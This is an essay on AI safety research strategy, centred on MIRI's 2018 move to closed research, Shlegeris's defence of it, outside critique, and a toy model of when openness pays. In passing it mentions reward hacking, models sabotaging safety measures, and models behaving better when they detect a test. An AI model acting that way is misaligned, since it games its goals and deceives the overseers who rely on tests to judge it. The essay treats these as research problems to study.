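# Focused research and public debate in AI safety strategy

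## The choice facing researchers who think they are right

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm that nobody intended. Researchers disagree about where the danger lies and which research could reduce it. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an internet forum in November 2019, Shlegeris asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half of the experts will think their research direction misguided. He was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI since the early 2000s. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that began funding AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has paid for several different approaches.

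Shlegeris's "half" was an impression, but later interviews are consistent with it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts. Many held what the interviewer called traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. The interviewer found more opposition to those views than expected, and the field seemed more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. With only 17 people, the interviews provide little evidence about the exact proportions.

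A research group that believes in its approach can expect some informed people to think the approach is wrong. The group can continue anyway and risk spending years on a mistake, or it can spend some of its working time explaining its assumptions to people who do not share them, whose responses may or may not be useful.

### Alignment and research agendas

Alignment, in the broadest sense, means getting an AI system to do what people want. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three uses of the word. Task reliability means that a system competently does what its developers and users ask. Social judiciousness means that it does not create or worsen harmful trends in society, such as discrimination or misinformation. Takeover avoidance means that it does not steer the world towards outcomes that people would not want. Researchers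 worried about takeover began using the phrase "AI alignment" around 2016, and takeover avoidance is still the sense that matters most in the disputes between MIRI and its critics. These researchers fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss.

A research agenda is a set of problems and methods that a group pursues because it accepts certain assumptions about the problem. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives an early example, the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which laid out five problems for researchers to work on:

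- side effects that damage things the designer forgot to mention
- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted
- oversight of systems whose work is too extensive for people to check in full
- safe exploration, so that a system can try new actions without causing harm
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training

Researchers can work on all five at the same time. Agendas conflict when they assume different things about how developers will build advanced AI and how it will fail. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind dozens of agendas, though its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. The largest agenda, which they call iterative alignment, means training a model, checking its behaviour and correcting it. They estimate that more than 500 people work on it full time.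 Its supporters assume, among other things, that progress will be fairly smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers without practice. Researchers working on another agenda, called control, suppose that early powerful systems are misaligned and are trying to defeat the safety measures, and ask how people could still get useful work out of them. Anyone who expects sabotage will find a model's good behaviour in training only slightly reassuring, while someone who expects smooth progress may think elaborate defences against sabotage are a poor use of scarce researchers.

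Researchers sometimes see another group's progress as harmful. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. Researchers who worry about misinformation want to reduce it, but those who worry about AI takeover may object because the same work makes models more competent, which they fear in a system with the wrong goals. They would want specific countermeasures alongside this work.

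Disagreements of this sort are mostly about what will happen and why. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, left out pairs from the same speaker, and looked for the points where the two lines of reasoning diverged. About 40% of these root disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. Podcast guests are not a sample of safety researchers, and language models did the sorting, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. If the pattern holds inside the field, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute, since people can test causal claims and wait to see whether forecasts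 come true. But some of the forecasts concern events after which it would be too late to change course.

### Opinion in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the argument had spread well beyond researchers. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, described many competing factions rather than two opposing sides. MIRI wants all AI development to stop until alignment is solved, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its staff members Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts terms for halting dangerous advances. Accelerationists want development to go faster. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the "AI ethics" camp favours regulation but tends to regard talk of human-level AI as a distraction from harms that AI already does. In June 2026 the writer Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh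 Qureshi about a growing group of "AI populists", who see AI as another way for corporate elites to concentrate power. Leaders of five large AI companies have put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere between roughly zero and 25%, according to Arb Research. A paper of November 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), rejects in its title the goal of most of the technical field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, reports a high level of agreement on what to study among its more than 100 contributors, who came from 13 countries and included staff of competing AI companies. Its long list of priorities runs from testing models before release to preparing society for misuse, and people can agree that everything on it deserves work but still disagree about which parts would prevent a catastrophe.

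### One agenda or several, closed or open

Researchers who think they are right face two choices that people often treat as one. The first is whether to put all their effort into the agenda they favour or to hedge by dividing their effort among agendas that rest on different assumptions, in case the favoured one is wrong. The second is whether to work in the open or to do closed research, where results stay inside the group unless someone decides to release them.

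MIRI has tried both open and closed research. From 2013 to 2018 it concentrated on foundational mathematics relevant to alignment, ran workshops for researchers from varied backgrounds, and paid for groups elsewhere to run their own. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal, as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported. Most of Shlegeris's technical work at MIRI was undisclosed, and he defended working without much outside criticism.

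The large AI companies run several agendas at once. At the end of 2025, Arb Research found that Google DeepMind had separate teams for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), human oversight of capable systems, and loss of control, as well as a published plan covering all of this work. OpenAI had at least as many safety teams but no public alignment agenda.

| | Closed | Open |
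|---|---|---|
| **One agenda** | MIRI after November 2018 | MIRI's mathematical programme and workshops, 2013–2018 |
| **Several agendas** | OpenAI in 2025, in part: many safety teams, no public alignment agenda | Google DeepMind in 2025: many safety teams, a published plan |

These examples fit their categories only roughly. OpenAI publishes a good deal of safety research, but outsiders cannot see the reasoning that connects its projects. Google DeepMind keeps commercial secrets, as any company does. MIRI had added a set of engineering projects to its mathematical programme in 2017, so "one agenda" is also a simplification, although both lines of work came from the same concern about smarter-than-human machines.

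The reasons for the two choices also differ. According to Axios, MIRI worried that publishing its results could help others towards a superintelligent machine that nobody could restrain. That is a reason for secrecy however many agendas a group has, but it doesn't support the view that outside critics have nothing to teach. A group can withhold its results and still invite a few trusted opponents to examine its assumptions, or it can publish everything and ignore the replies.

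### Who counts as an outsider

Outside critique means criticism of an agenda's assumptions by people who do not work on it. Many of these outsiders are full-time safety researchers elsewhere because, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes, AI companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do the safety research that universities might have done. Much of the relevant expertise therefore belongs to people with their own agendas to defend.

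**Engaged critics** know the work well and discuss it at length. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, is an engaged critic of MIRI. In March 2022, MIRI published *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a long exchange between Shah and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. It began with Shah's summary of, and comments on, an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Richard Ngo. Criticism at this depth takes a great deal of time on both sides. It differs from an occasional comment by a reader who has seen one post, and evidence about the value of one does not apply to the other.

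Academics from neighbouring fields bring relevant expertise. MIRI had worked on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz wrote critical assessments of its proposals. Shlegeris said that he understood their objections and found them unpersuasive, but admitted that disagreeing with the most obvious class of experts is "always tricky". He did think Schwarz was probably right that MIRI's paper had neglected the existing literature. One participant in the session suggested that the two sides were answering different questions. Philosophers mostly want to know what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers want to know what procedure to build into a machine, and a philosopher can hold a theory of rational choice without wanting machines to follow it step by step. Another participant replied that MIRI's work did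 bear on the philosophers' question. In exchanges like this, it is hard to tell from outside whether the experts missed the point or the insiders were too quick to think so.

Generalist forecasters know little about any one agenda, but some of them, called superforecasters, have a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions, usually about events within a year or so. Nobody has a comparable record on questions about AI decades ahead.

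**The general public** has neither the technical background nor the forecasting record, but it elects the governments that could regulate AI. Public debate is argument addressed to the public or open to anyone who wishes to join. Safety groups have begun to pay for an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a single paid collaboration between ControlAI, a British nonprofit, and an established creator drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. View counts measure reach, but they do not show whether anyone found a flaw in the argument, which is what a researcher would want from a critic.

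### Why the choice is harder here than in most sciences

A chemist can usually discover in the laboratory that a theory is mistaken, but alignment researchers cannot run the decisive experiment because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that researchers cannot directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned. They have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty in present models or experiments on small models deliberately made to misbehave, and then judge how far the results carry over. Because researchers share assumptions, methods and biases, they tend to make these judgements wrong in the same direction, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. This is a reason to want critics who start from other assumptions, although they cannot run the decisive experiment either.

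Researchers have much more to observe than they had in 2019. Behaviour that undermines human control was once theoretical but is now a major practical problem for safety testing, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Some of that behaviour makes the observations unreliable. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, which would lead a researcher who trusts the test to the wrong conclusion.

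There may also be a deadline. MIRI holds that the field is not on course to solve alignment before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI. Of the five company leaders in Arb Research's list, three expected AI to take over AI research completely between mid-2027 and 2035, and a fourth expected superintelligence by 2030. If the deadline is short, each month researchers spend explaining themselves takes up a larger share of the time left. They also have less time to recover from a wrong agenda, so a short deadline does not by itself favour either course. Governments face a similar problem, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the "evidence dilemma". As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it, waiting for perfect evidence is not always possible, and acting without enough evidence also carries risks.

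Finally, some errors may be impossible to undo, though experts disagree about this too. Koçak and colleagues compare the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. Yampolskiy replies that people can repair the damage after a computer security failure but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. If LeCun is right, researchers will probably discover that an agenda is mistaken through failures that people survive and learn from, as in other branches of engineering. But researchers must find the fatal mistakes beforehand, largely by argument, if Yampolskiy is right, and whom they argue with then matters much more.

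## The argument for working without outside critics, and what came of it at MIRI

### The reasons for the 2018 policy

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the move to closed research in a post that several colleagues helped him write. MIRI called its research "nondisclosed-by-default", and staff would usually release a result only if they expected a specific safety benefit. The policy covered most of its work, including projects it had begun in 2017 and was hiring engineers to expand. In some of these, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting a very large number of settings step by step to reduce errors. MIRI thought that systems built this way would be too opaque to align.

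Soares described the aim as "deconfusion", by which he meant getting to where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he was confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty, he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians developed. He thought researchers were still similarly confused about ideas such as "optimization" and "alignment".

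Part of the case for secrecy follows from this view of the work. Soares argued that half-formed ideas are of little use to other people. For example, Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and most scientists could reasonably skip them and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. Practising AI researchers had no use for logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them, though they may not have been at fault, since Soares admitted that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining themselves.

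MIRI also felt pressed for time because its leaders regarded advanced AI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, and the pace of machine learning progress alarmed many of the staff. They expected to reach the important insights sooner if they spent their time on research instead of justifying their intuitions to a wide audience. Working privately could also help them focus. Soares noted that people working alone or far from others have often done the early work in a science, and that startup founders value a period of secrecy, but he did not consider this a major reason by itself.

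MIRI also feared that publishing its research would help people build more powerful AI. Soares could not tell in advance what a successful theory of alignment would be like. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which computes with upper and lower bounds to track rounding errors and does not make ordinary calculations faster. MIRI should publish a theory like that as widely as possible. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though a programmer can run an image classifier without thinking much about probability. Publishing that kind of theory could speed up development of the systems MIRI feared.

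This worry affected how researchers thought as well as what they published. Some of them, including Soares, reported shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They said they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Under the new policy, they could have the idea first and decide later whether it was safe to release. The evidence for this benefit is self-reported, and Soares offered no comparison of what the researchers produced in the two settings.

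These reasons do not all apply equally at once. Haste matters most if advanced AI is close, but the danger of aiding AI capabilities then matters less, because a new theory would have little time to influence mainstream research. Soares acknowledged this, but said that MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing and that he would not commit to a course that was safe only if advanced AI was close.

MIRI's own list of costs was frank:

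- It would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they were.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its insights.
- It would get fewer ideas and less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Secrecy would bring social costs and administrative work.

Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but he still expected the policy to speed up the research considerably. MIRI would try to make up for the harm to recruitment, and he was not very worried about slowing other researchers down. MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks in full, including the lost feedback. The list of drawbacks does not include the possibility that a group that hears less criticism will spend longer on a mistaken idea.

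Readers of Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a forum post that linked to the policy, were broadly sympathetic but pointed out other people it would hurt. Donald Hobson mentioned future recruits, who prepare by reading MIRI's publications years before they apply. A reader planning a dissertation on a related subject did not want to spend it rediscovering things that MIRI already knew. Another reader, John Maxwell, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent's efforts to change its surroundings, which he believed had little in common. He could raise this point from Soares's outline of the research, but he could not check whether the confusion affected the technical work, because it was unpublished.

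### Shlegeris's argument

A year later, in the question-and-answer session of November 2019, Shlegeris defended the policy on grounds that have nothing to do with dangerous leaks. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Either MIRI's agenda is sound or it is not.
2. If it is sound, MIRI should pursue it wholeheartedly.
3. More public discussion would hardly change MIRI's beliefs.
4. So MIRI loses little if its policy makes public discussion more costly.

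The opening premise is hard to dispute, except that agendas can be partly right. The advice to pursue a sound agenda wholeheartedly does not help a group whose agenda is unsound, which is the group that would gain most from criticism. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that public discussion would not change MIRI's mind.

Shlegeris had some evidence for this argument. MIRI had gained very little from its contact with academic decision theorists. Its strategy had not changed much even after conversations with highly engaged people who saw the problem differently, such as Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI when MIRI announced its policy. Shlegeris also doubted that alignment researchers had the means to judge one another's arguments. Physicists have had a long time to learn which kinds of argument go wrong, and he did not think alignment had a comparable tradition.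 So it seemed reasonable to him for people with different intuitions to work separately for a while and hope that some of them would produce something persuasive.

But a group may fail to change its mind because its critics have nothing to teach it, or because it does not know how to learn from them. Shlegeris acknowledged that MIRI might be totally confused about how to think about the whole subject, but wrote that he would be surprised if it worked this out soon, given that it had not done so yet. His answer is honest, but it is a weak defence because a group that was wrong and had excellent critics could say the same. He added that he often changed his own mind after talking to people with other views, including some who had not engaged very deeply, so criticism was evidently reaching individuals at MIRI without having much effect on its plans.

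Shlegeris also conceded that by engaging less with critics, MIRI was probably making it more likely that its whole approach was mistaken, but he thought the gamble worth taking. He worried very little about losing people who would not have read the work closely anyway, and more about losing deeply engaged outsiders such as Christiano, who had made significant contributions to MIRI's research and could now see less of it. His argument therefore gives MIRI hardly any reason to neglect its engaged critics, though it does give a reason to neglect comment threads.

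### Karnofsky's experience with public comment

Shlegeris relied on the account of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who by then ran Open Philanthropy. In 2007 Karnofsky had accused large foundations of astonishing arrogance for keeping their reasoning confidential. Ten years later he had changed his mind about much of this. He and his colleagues had published their reasoning in detail for nearly a decade, and he could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new point and changed their views. Most of the valuable criticism came from a small number of people who followed the work closely and usually came to know the staff. He also thought that careless public argument could damage relations with those people.

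Karnofsky had a decade of comments to look back on. MIRI had put much less effort into explaining itself, as Shlegeris acknowledged, so the fact that it had heard little of value is weaker evidence that outside critics aren't useful. Karnofsky also drew a milder conclusion. He kept publishing a lot for a grantmaker, partly because writing for the public clarified his thinking and showed him which parts of it were most controversial. He also believed that published work attracted people who could later become informed critics.

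Several readers thought this last point undermined his account, because some people become interested and well informed by reading an organisation's published work and then get in touch privately. If their advice is counted as private, public writing will appear useless, even though it attracted and informed the advisers. One reader compared Karnofsky with a venture capital firm that largely ignores business plans from strangers. Founders with good plans therefore do not send them, and the firm concludes that strangers have bad plans. Other readers said that Open Philanthropy's published research had saved them months of work, a benefit an organisation misses if it counts only what it has learned itself.

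Karnofsky agreed that publication worked as an advertisement. He thought this was a reason to share enough to interest potential critics, which takes far less effort than answering criticism comprehensively. Open Philanthropy had already published lists of questions and asked for help with them, and he had become fairly convinced that people without much context would rarely raise anything new. He also admitted that he had changed his mind partly because he was no longer an outsider who wanted information.

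His experience is good evidence that comments from casual readers rarely change an expert group's conclusions, but it also suggests that such a group needs engaged critics. A closed group also cannot know how much criticism it has missed. After 2018, MIRI could learn nothing about the quality of its unpublished work from the lack of outside criticism, because outsiders had not seen the work.

### How likely does useful criticism have to be?

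Some invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of being sound. Closed work on it is worth 100 if it is sound and nothing if it is unsound. A less ambitious fallback is worth 20. Working openly reduces the agenda's output by 10%, because researchers spend time explaining themselves. If the agenda is unsound, critics have a chance *q* of exposing it, in which case the group switches to the fallback.

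Closed work is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30.

Open work is worth (0.3 × 90) + (0.7 × *q* × 20) = 27 + 14*q*.

Open work is better if 27 + 14*q* is greater than 30, that is, if *q* is greater than 3/14, or about 21%. In general, the break-even value of *q* is *pcV* / ((1 − *p*)*F*), where *p* is the chance that the agenda is sound, *V* is its value if sound, *c* is the share of output lost to openness, and *F* is the value of the fallback. The table varies one number at a time.

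| Change | Closed work | Open work | Openness wins if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 27 + 14*q* | 21% |
| 25% chance that the agenda is sound | 25 | 22.5 + 15*q* | 17% |
| 50% chance | 50 | 45 + 10*q* | 50% |
| 70% chance | 70 | 63 + 6*q* | never |
| Openness costs 5% of output | 30 | 28.5 + 14*q* | 11% |
| Openness costs 20% | 30 | 24 + 14*q* | 43% |
| Fallback worth 25 | 30 | 27 + 17.5*q* | 17% |
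| Fallback worth 10 | 30 | 27 + 7*q* | 43% |
| Sound agenda worth 200 | 60 | 54 + 14*q* | 43% |

The more confident a group is in its agenda, the much better its critics must be to justify the time they take. If the group gives its agenda a 50% chance of being sound, critics must be able to catch half of all unsound agendas. Above two-thirds, even infallible critics are not worth the time. This is a problem because overconfidence is one of the things critics might correct. A group that believes the chance is 50% when it is really 30% will turn away critics with a 40% chance of exposing an unsound agenda, when anything above 21% would have been enough. If the chance is only 20%, closed work on the agenda is worth no more than the fallback, and critics are worth the time if they would catch more than 12.5% of unsound agendas.

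The group could also gain more from openness than it could lose. With useless critics it ends up with 27 instead of 30, and with perfect critics it ends up with 41.

In practice, *q* depends on both whether critics find the flaw and whether the group believes them. If critics would spot a fatal flaw 60% of the time and the group listens to them half the time, *q* is 30% and the critics are worth having. If the group listens only a quarter of the time, *q* is 15% and working without them is better. Shlegeris's premise that discussion would not change MIRI's beliefs could therefore be true because of MIRI's own habits, in which case changing those habits might help more than excluding critics. The group may also find some flaws unaided, so *q* should count only the additional ones that critics would expose.

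Other complications favour closed work. Critics may talk a group out of a sound agenda, and each percentage point of risk that they will do so raises the break-even point by 1.5 points, so a 10% risk moves it from 21% to 36%. Publishing may also help people build dangerous systems. Each unit of expected harm raises the break-even point by about 7 points, and once the harm reaches 11 units, openness cannot be the better choice. A reader who shares MIRI's fear about capabilities could accept everything else in the example and still keep the results private.

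That reader would have less reason to refuse a few trusted critics. If confidential discussion with them reduces the agenda's output by 2%, it is still worthwhile as long as they have a better than 4% chance of exposing an unsound agenda. The loss may be even smaller if, like Christiano, they also contribute ideas.

### How MIRI responded to critics before 2018

MIRI's most prominent early critic, before the policy, was Karnofsky. After GiveWell received requests to evaluate MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* that its claims about the importance of its work were wrong and badly argued. He thought the work might increase the risk of a catastrophe and doubted that MIRI had the right people or structure for it. He also rejected the argument that a small chance of MIRI being right justified supporting it. The post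 became the most-upvoted article ever on the forum LessWrong, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum. Karnofsky later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk.

The institute took the criticism of its management well. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that Karnofsky's objections were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. When Muehlhauser took over and called the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He listed many improvements, though a good number of them predated the critique.

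Yudkowsky conceded less on the theory. Part of the dispute was whether developers could avoid the danger by building AI as a "tool" that answers questions instead of an "agent" that acts. He accepted that there might be some difference in safety, but replied that the mathematics would not be much easier to get right for a tool, even if the word sounded safer.

In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to a programme of mathematical research called Agent Foundations, whose results it was still publishing when the closed projects began. Open Philanthropy reviewed this work in 2016 before deciding on a grant. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for the review. Four technical advisers, seven outside computer science professors and an outside graduate student reviewed the papers, while Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and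 why it mattered. The investigators and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one notable exception. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. There was also a strong consensus that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but decided against it and gave $500,000 instead.

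MIRI had predicted the poor reception, saying that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. The prediction came true, but it would also have come true if the work had been weak. One small piece of evidence in MIRI's favor is that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about the work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others.

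What happened next supports openness, at least as a way of raising money. One of the five results, logical induction, had no outside review in 2016 because it was not yet written up and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential. A year later, an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety reviewed it very positively. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of this review, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it now had firmer grounds for thinking the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

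None of this seems to have changed MIRI's technical direction much. The projects of 2017 came from ideas that Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein had developed, and Fallenstein had begun the earliest of the work around 2015. Soares told readers in 2018 that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new research either. The advisers had warned that MIRI's mathematics would be of little use if deep learning succeeded soon, and much the same objection applies to some of the new projects, which were an attempt to replace the foundations of deep learning. MIRI's answer was that nobody could align a deep learning system in the first place. This record supports Shlegeris's claim that outside criticism did little to change MIRI's strategy, but it does not show whether the critics were wrong.

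### The closed years, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to "die soon". In its review of that year, MIRI reported steady and significant progress, though much slower than it wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. It had added three researchers and now expected to hire six to eight by the end of 2019, short of its target of ten.

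The same review shows how keeping research private interfered with one of MIRI's own checks. Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations research, had predicted MIRI's 2018 progress in five areas of its mathematical work, on a scale where 1 meant limited and 3 meant modest. The published results fell short of his predictions in three areas, most clearly in research on how an agent can model a world that contains it, where he had predicted 3 and scored the results at 1. The results matched his predictions in the other two. But more of the research had stayed private than he had expected, so MIRI warned against treating the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would decide to disclose.

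Money turned out to be less of a problem than MIRI had feared. Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 over two years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), and saw the advantages and disadvantages much as it had before. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and spent slightly more than $7.4 million, about twice what it had spent in 2018. MIRI had a large, well-known funder willing to support work it could not inspect in full, which a new group could hardly count on.

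In December 2020 Soares announced that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He explained in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that he meant neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. They had also lost hope because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought remained. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the projects, and others started something new. MIRI's research leaders were still pessimistic about most approaches that people elsewhere were taking.

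MIRI had hoped that secrecy would speed up its research. Perhaps it did, but not by enough to save the projects.

Another part of the episode is more favourable to closed work. MIRI noticed that the projects were failing and said so publicly, about three years after they began. During the pandemic many of its researchers had lived and worked together in quiet rural places, and they felt that this had led to more decisive experiments and quicker changes of course. The biggest of these changes was giving up the 2017 projects. So a secluded group can abandon its favourite idea without outsiders forcing it to. In the invented example, *q* stands for the question of whether outsiders could have helped it do so a year or two earlier.

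### A second closed project and the turn to policy

After 2020 MIRI looked for better plans, supported some research on a smaller scale and published several of its long discussions with other researchers. It also mentored a new team privately. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), an online dialogue, Kwa and three teammates described working under Soares's loose guidance on a project that began in September 2022. Soares talked with them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. He withheld most of his detailed ideas because he thought they could help people build more capable AI.

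The team needed Soares's approval to share anything he had told them. Because the purpose of the project was to absorb his way of thinking, they had trouble telling which of their own ideas came from his. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything, and he thought they had been too cautious.

Kwa's team talked to Shlegeris, an outsider to the project, late in their work. He pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. Shlegeris's main point was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for them to expect easy discoveries. This single conversation apparently changed Kwa's judgement with very little effort. Shlegeris was an unusually well-placed critic, though, since he had worked at MIRI and needed little explanation.

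Some of Kwa's teammates were less negative. Jeremy Gillen considered the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett placed himself between Kwa and Gillen. He was disappointed by the lack of progress, but thought he now understood a view of the problem that nobody could get from MIRI's publications alone. They wrote this without input from Soares, who replied afterwards.

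By then MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope in technical research, both their own and everyone else's, and thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made advanced AI seem closer, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI had said in 2018 that its time was better spent on research than on outreach, but it now put public communication first and aimed the campaign that followed at people far outside the field. Some technical research continued, and one staff member dissented from the decision in a footnote, arguing that over the longer term research was still what MIRI did best.

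### What one failed programme can show

When MIRI announced the policy in 2018, Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. It has generated some, but a single failure is weak evidence about closed research in general, because most ambitious research fails. In the invented example, the agenda has a 70% chance of being unsound whether or not outsiders can read the results. Suppose one person thinks that closure makes no difference and such programmes fail 70% of the time either way, while another thinks that closed ones fail 80% of the time. An observer who initially considered the two views equally likely should give the second a probability of only about 53% after seeing one closed programme fail.

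The closest comparison is MIRI's earlier open programme, which Open Philanthropy thought had also made limited progress. A MIRI employee was more generous in late 2025, in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), calling Agent Foundations a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to how AI researchers discuss agency. The employee also said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been absolutely the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates do not quite fit the projects that MIRI gave up in December 2020, so the employee may have meant other work. In any case, the employee judged Agent Foundations by its influence on other researchers, and unpublished work has little chance of influencing them.

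How much outside critics could have helped MIRI depends on which of Soares's three explanations is right. If the theory was flawed, people who did not share MIRI's assumptions had the best chance of noticing, and MIRI probably lost time by working in secret. If the team executed a good idea badly, an experienced engineer might have helped more than a philosophical opponent, and could have done so under a confidentiality agreement. If the problem was too hard, critics could at most have persuaded MIRI to stop sooner. In 2020 Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory.

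Shlegeris now works at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded with Ryan Greenblatt, he said that several other issues contributed about as much as AI takeover, or perhaps more, to his uncertainty about how well the future will go. Soares's explanation of 2020 leaves the cause of the failure open, and outsiders have little evidence with which to settle it. In the fundraiser discussion, a reader asked which of MIRI's past projects had been justifiable failures and what they showed about the team's ability to carry out new ones. The employee named the research push as a bet worth making, but could offer nothing from past projects that would help an outsider judge future ones, since MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before.

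## When a field gains from researchers who do not converge

MIRI's closed programme failed, but a field can benefit from a group that pursues an unlikely idea even if the group makes no progress. If everyone works on whatever looks best today, nobody will find out whether a less promising approach is better. Shlegeris touched on this when he said that people with different intuitions might reasonably work apart for a while. Philosophers of science have long argued about how much stubbornness a field needs, and since 2007 some of them have studied the question with computer simulations.

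### Popper, Kuhn and Lakatos on keeping a theory alive

When an experiment contradicts a theory, the fault may lie in the instrument or in a side assumption, and somebody has to defend the theory for long enough to find out. Karl Popper defended this kind of stubbornness, although for most of his career he held that scientists should try as hard as they can to overthrow their own theories. He wrote in 1963 that scientists who accept defeat too easily may never discover that they were very nearly right, and in 1970 that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play".

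Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, collects these passages and finds two problems with them. Dogmatism helps only if the theory is nearly right, which its defenders cannot know. And a scientist can follow a rule such as "do not give up a theory too quickly" without being dogmatic. *Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism* adds that Popper had no objective measure of how much dogmatism is right. Rowbottom's second point is useful to a research group, which can keep working on its agenda through some bad results while admitting that the agenda may well be wrong.

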